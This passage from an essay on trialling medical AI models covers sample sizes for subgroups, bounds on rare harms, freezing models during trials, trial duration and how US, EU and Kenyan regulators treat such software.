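A trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between two equal halves of its patients as to detect an overall effect of the same size. In this example, that is roughly 69,000 people in each arm if patients are assigned individually. Most subgroup results will therefore be too uncertain to prove a difference, but they can still show where to look for harm.

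In their trials, Tan and colleagues excluded people who were pregnant or had a known mental disorder, and Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help for their mental health. The results therefore can't support using a model for these groups.

Rare harms are the hardest to study. If none of the *n* patients in a trial experiences a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. In the AMIE study, the supervising doctors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations for safety reasons, but the true rate of such stops could still be up to 3%. With 17,300 patients and no cases, the upper limit would be about 1 in 5,800.

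The researchers should decide before the trial which harms to count, including missed emergencies, delayed treatment, and needless tests and their complications, because the training rewards may not account for any of these. An independent board should review the results during the trial and have the power to stop it. The Penda trial's board held its first review after 1,000 patients.

### Model updates and slow trials

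Unlike a drug, a model may change during a trial. After 50 conversations, Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected little loss of quality, but their results combine data from two systems.

In a trial of rubric training, the researchers should keep the model's parameters, its instructions and any reference material it can search unchanged. A company that supplies the model should agree in writing not to change or withdraw it. If a safety problem requires a repair, the researchers should report results from before and after it. If the repair applies to both models, both groups should receive it on the same day. The researchers should test an improved model in a new group alongside the existing ones, because comparing its patients with those from earlier months would mix up the effect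 of the model with that of the season.

Many developers object that trials take too long, because a model may be obsolete before the results appear. This is partly true. Agweyu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025 and describe their results as a benchmark for that time, not a lasting estimate of what such tools can do.

Most of the time passed after enrolment, though. The 16 Penda clinics enrolled about 600 patients each in 12 weeks. The researchers submitted their paper five months later, and the journal accepted it in June 2026. At the same pace, each clinic in the larger trial would need about four weeks to enrol 200 patients, plus 30 days of follow-up. Finding 520 clinics would be much harder than waiting for the results, although a health service that already runs one app across many clinics could do it. The model itself would cost little, since AI Consult's model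 cost an average of four US cents per patient.

A trial of a training method can also stay useful after the model is out of date. If a reward based on complete groups of criteria reduced admissions and a weighted sum did not, developers would have a reason to use the grouped reward for their next model. They would still have to check that the result holds for a model with different abilities, preferably by adding the new model to a trial that is already running.

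Releasing the model everywhere and evaluating it later would be slower. It would also leave researchers without a comparison group, as happened with the QOF.

### What regulators require

Regulators generally do not require a trial like this one. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Software that advises patients directly is not exempt. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software, many products reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which rarely requires a trial that measures patient outcomes.

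The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates they expect to make and how they will test each one. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. For a rubric-trained model, the plan could specify the unrewarded criteria and the lowest acceptable score for urgent care.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation of every device, with more evidence for riskier ones, and continued monitoring after sale. The evaluation can include a clinical study, but the regulation does not require a randomised comparison for all medical software. Neither the American nor the European rules require a developer to compare a trained model with its base model.

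Some tools fall outside device regulation. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that AI Consult was outside its authority, so the Penda trial needed no permission from a device regulator. The researchers still got approval from an ethics committee, two county governments and the national science commission.
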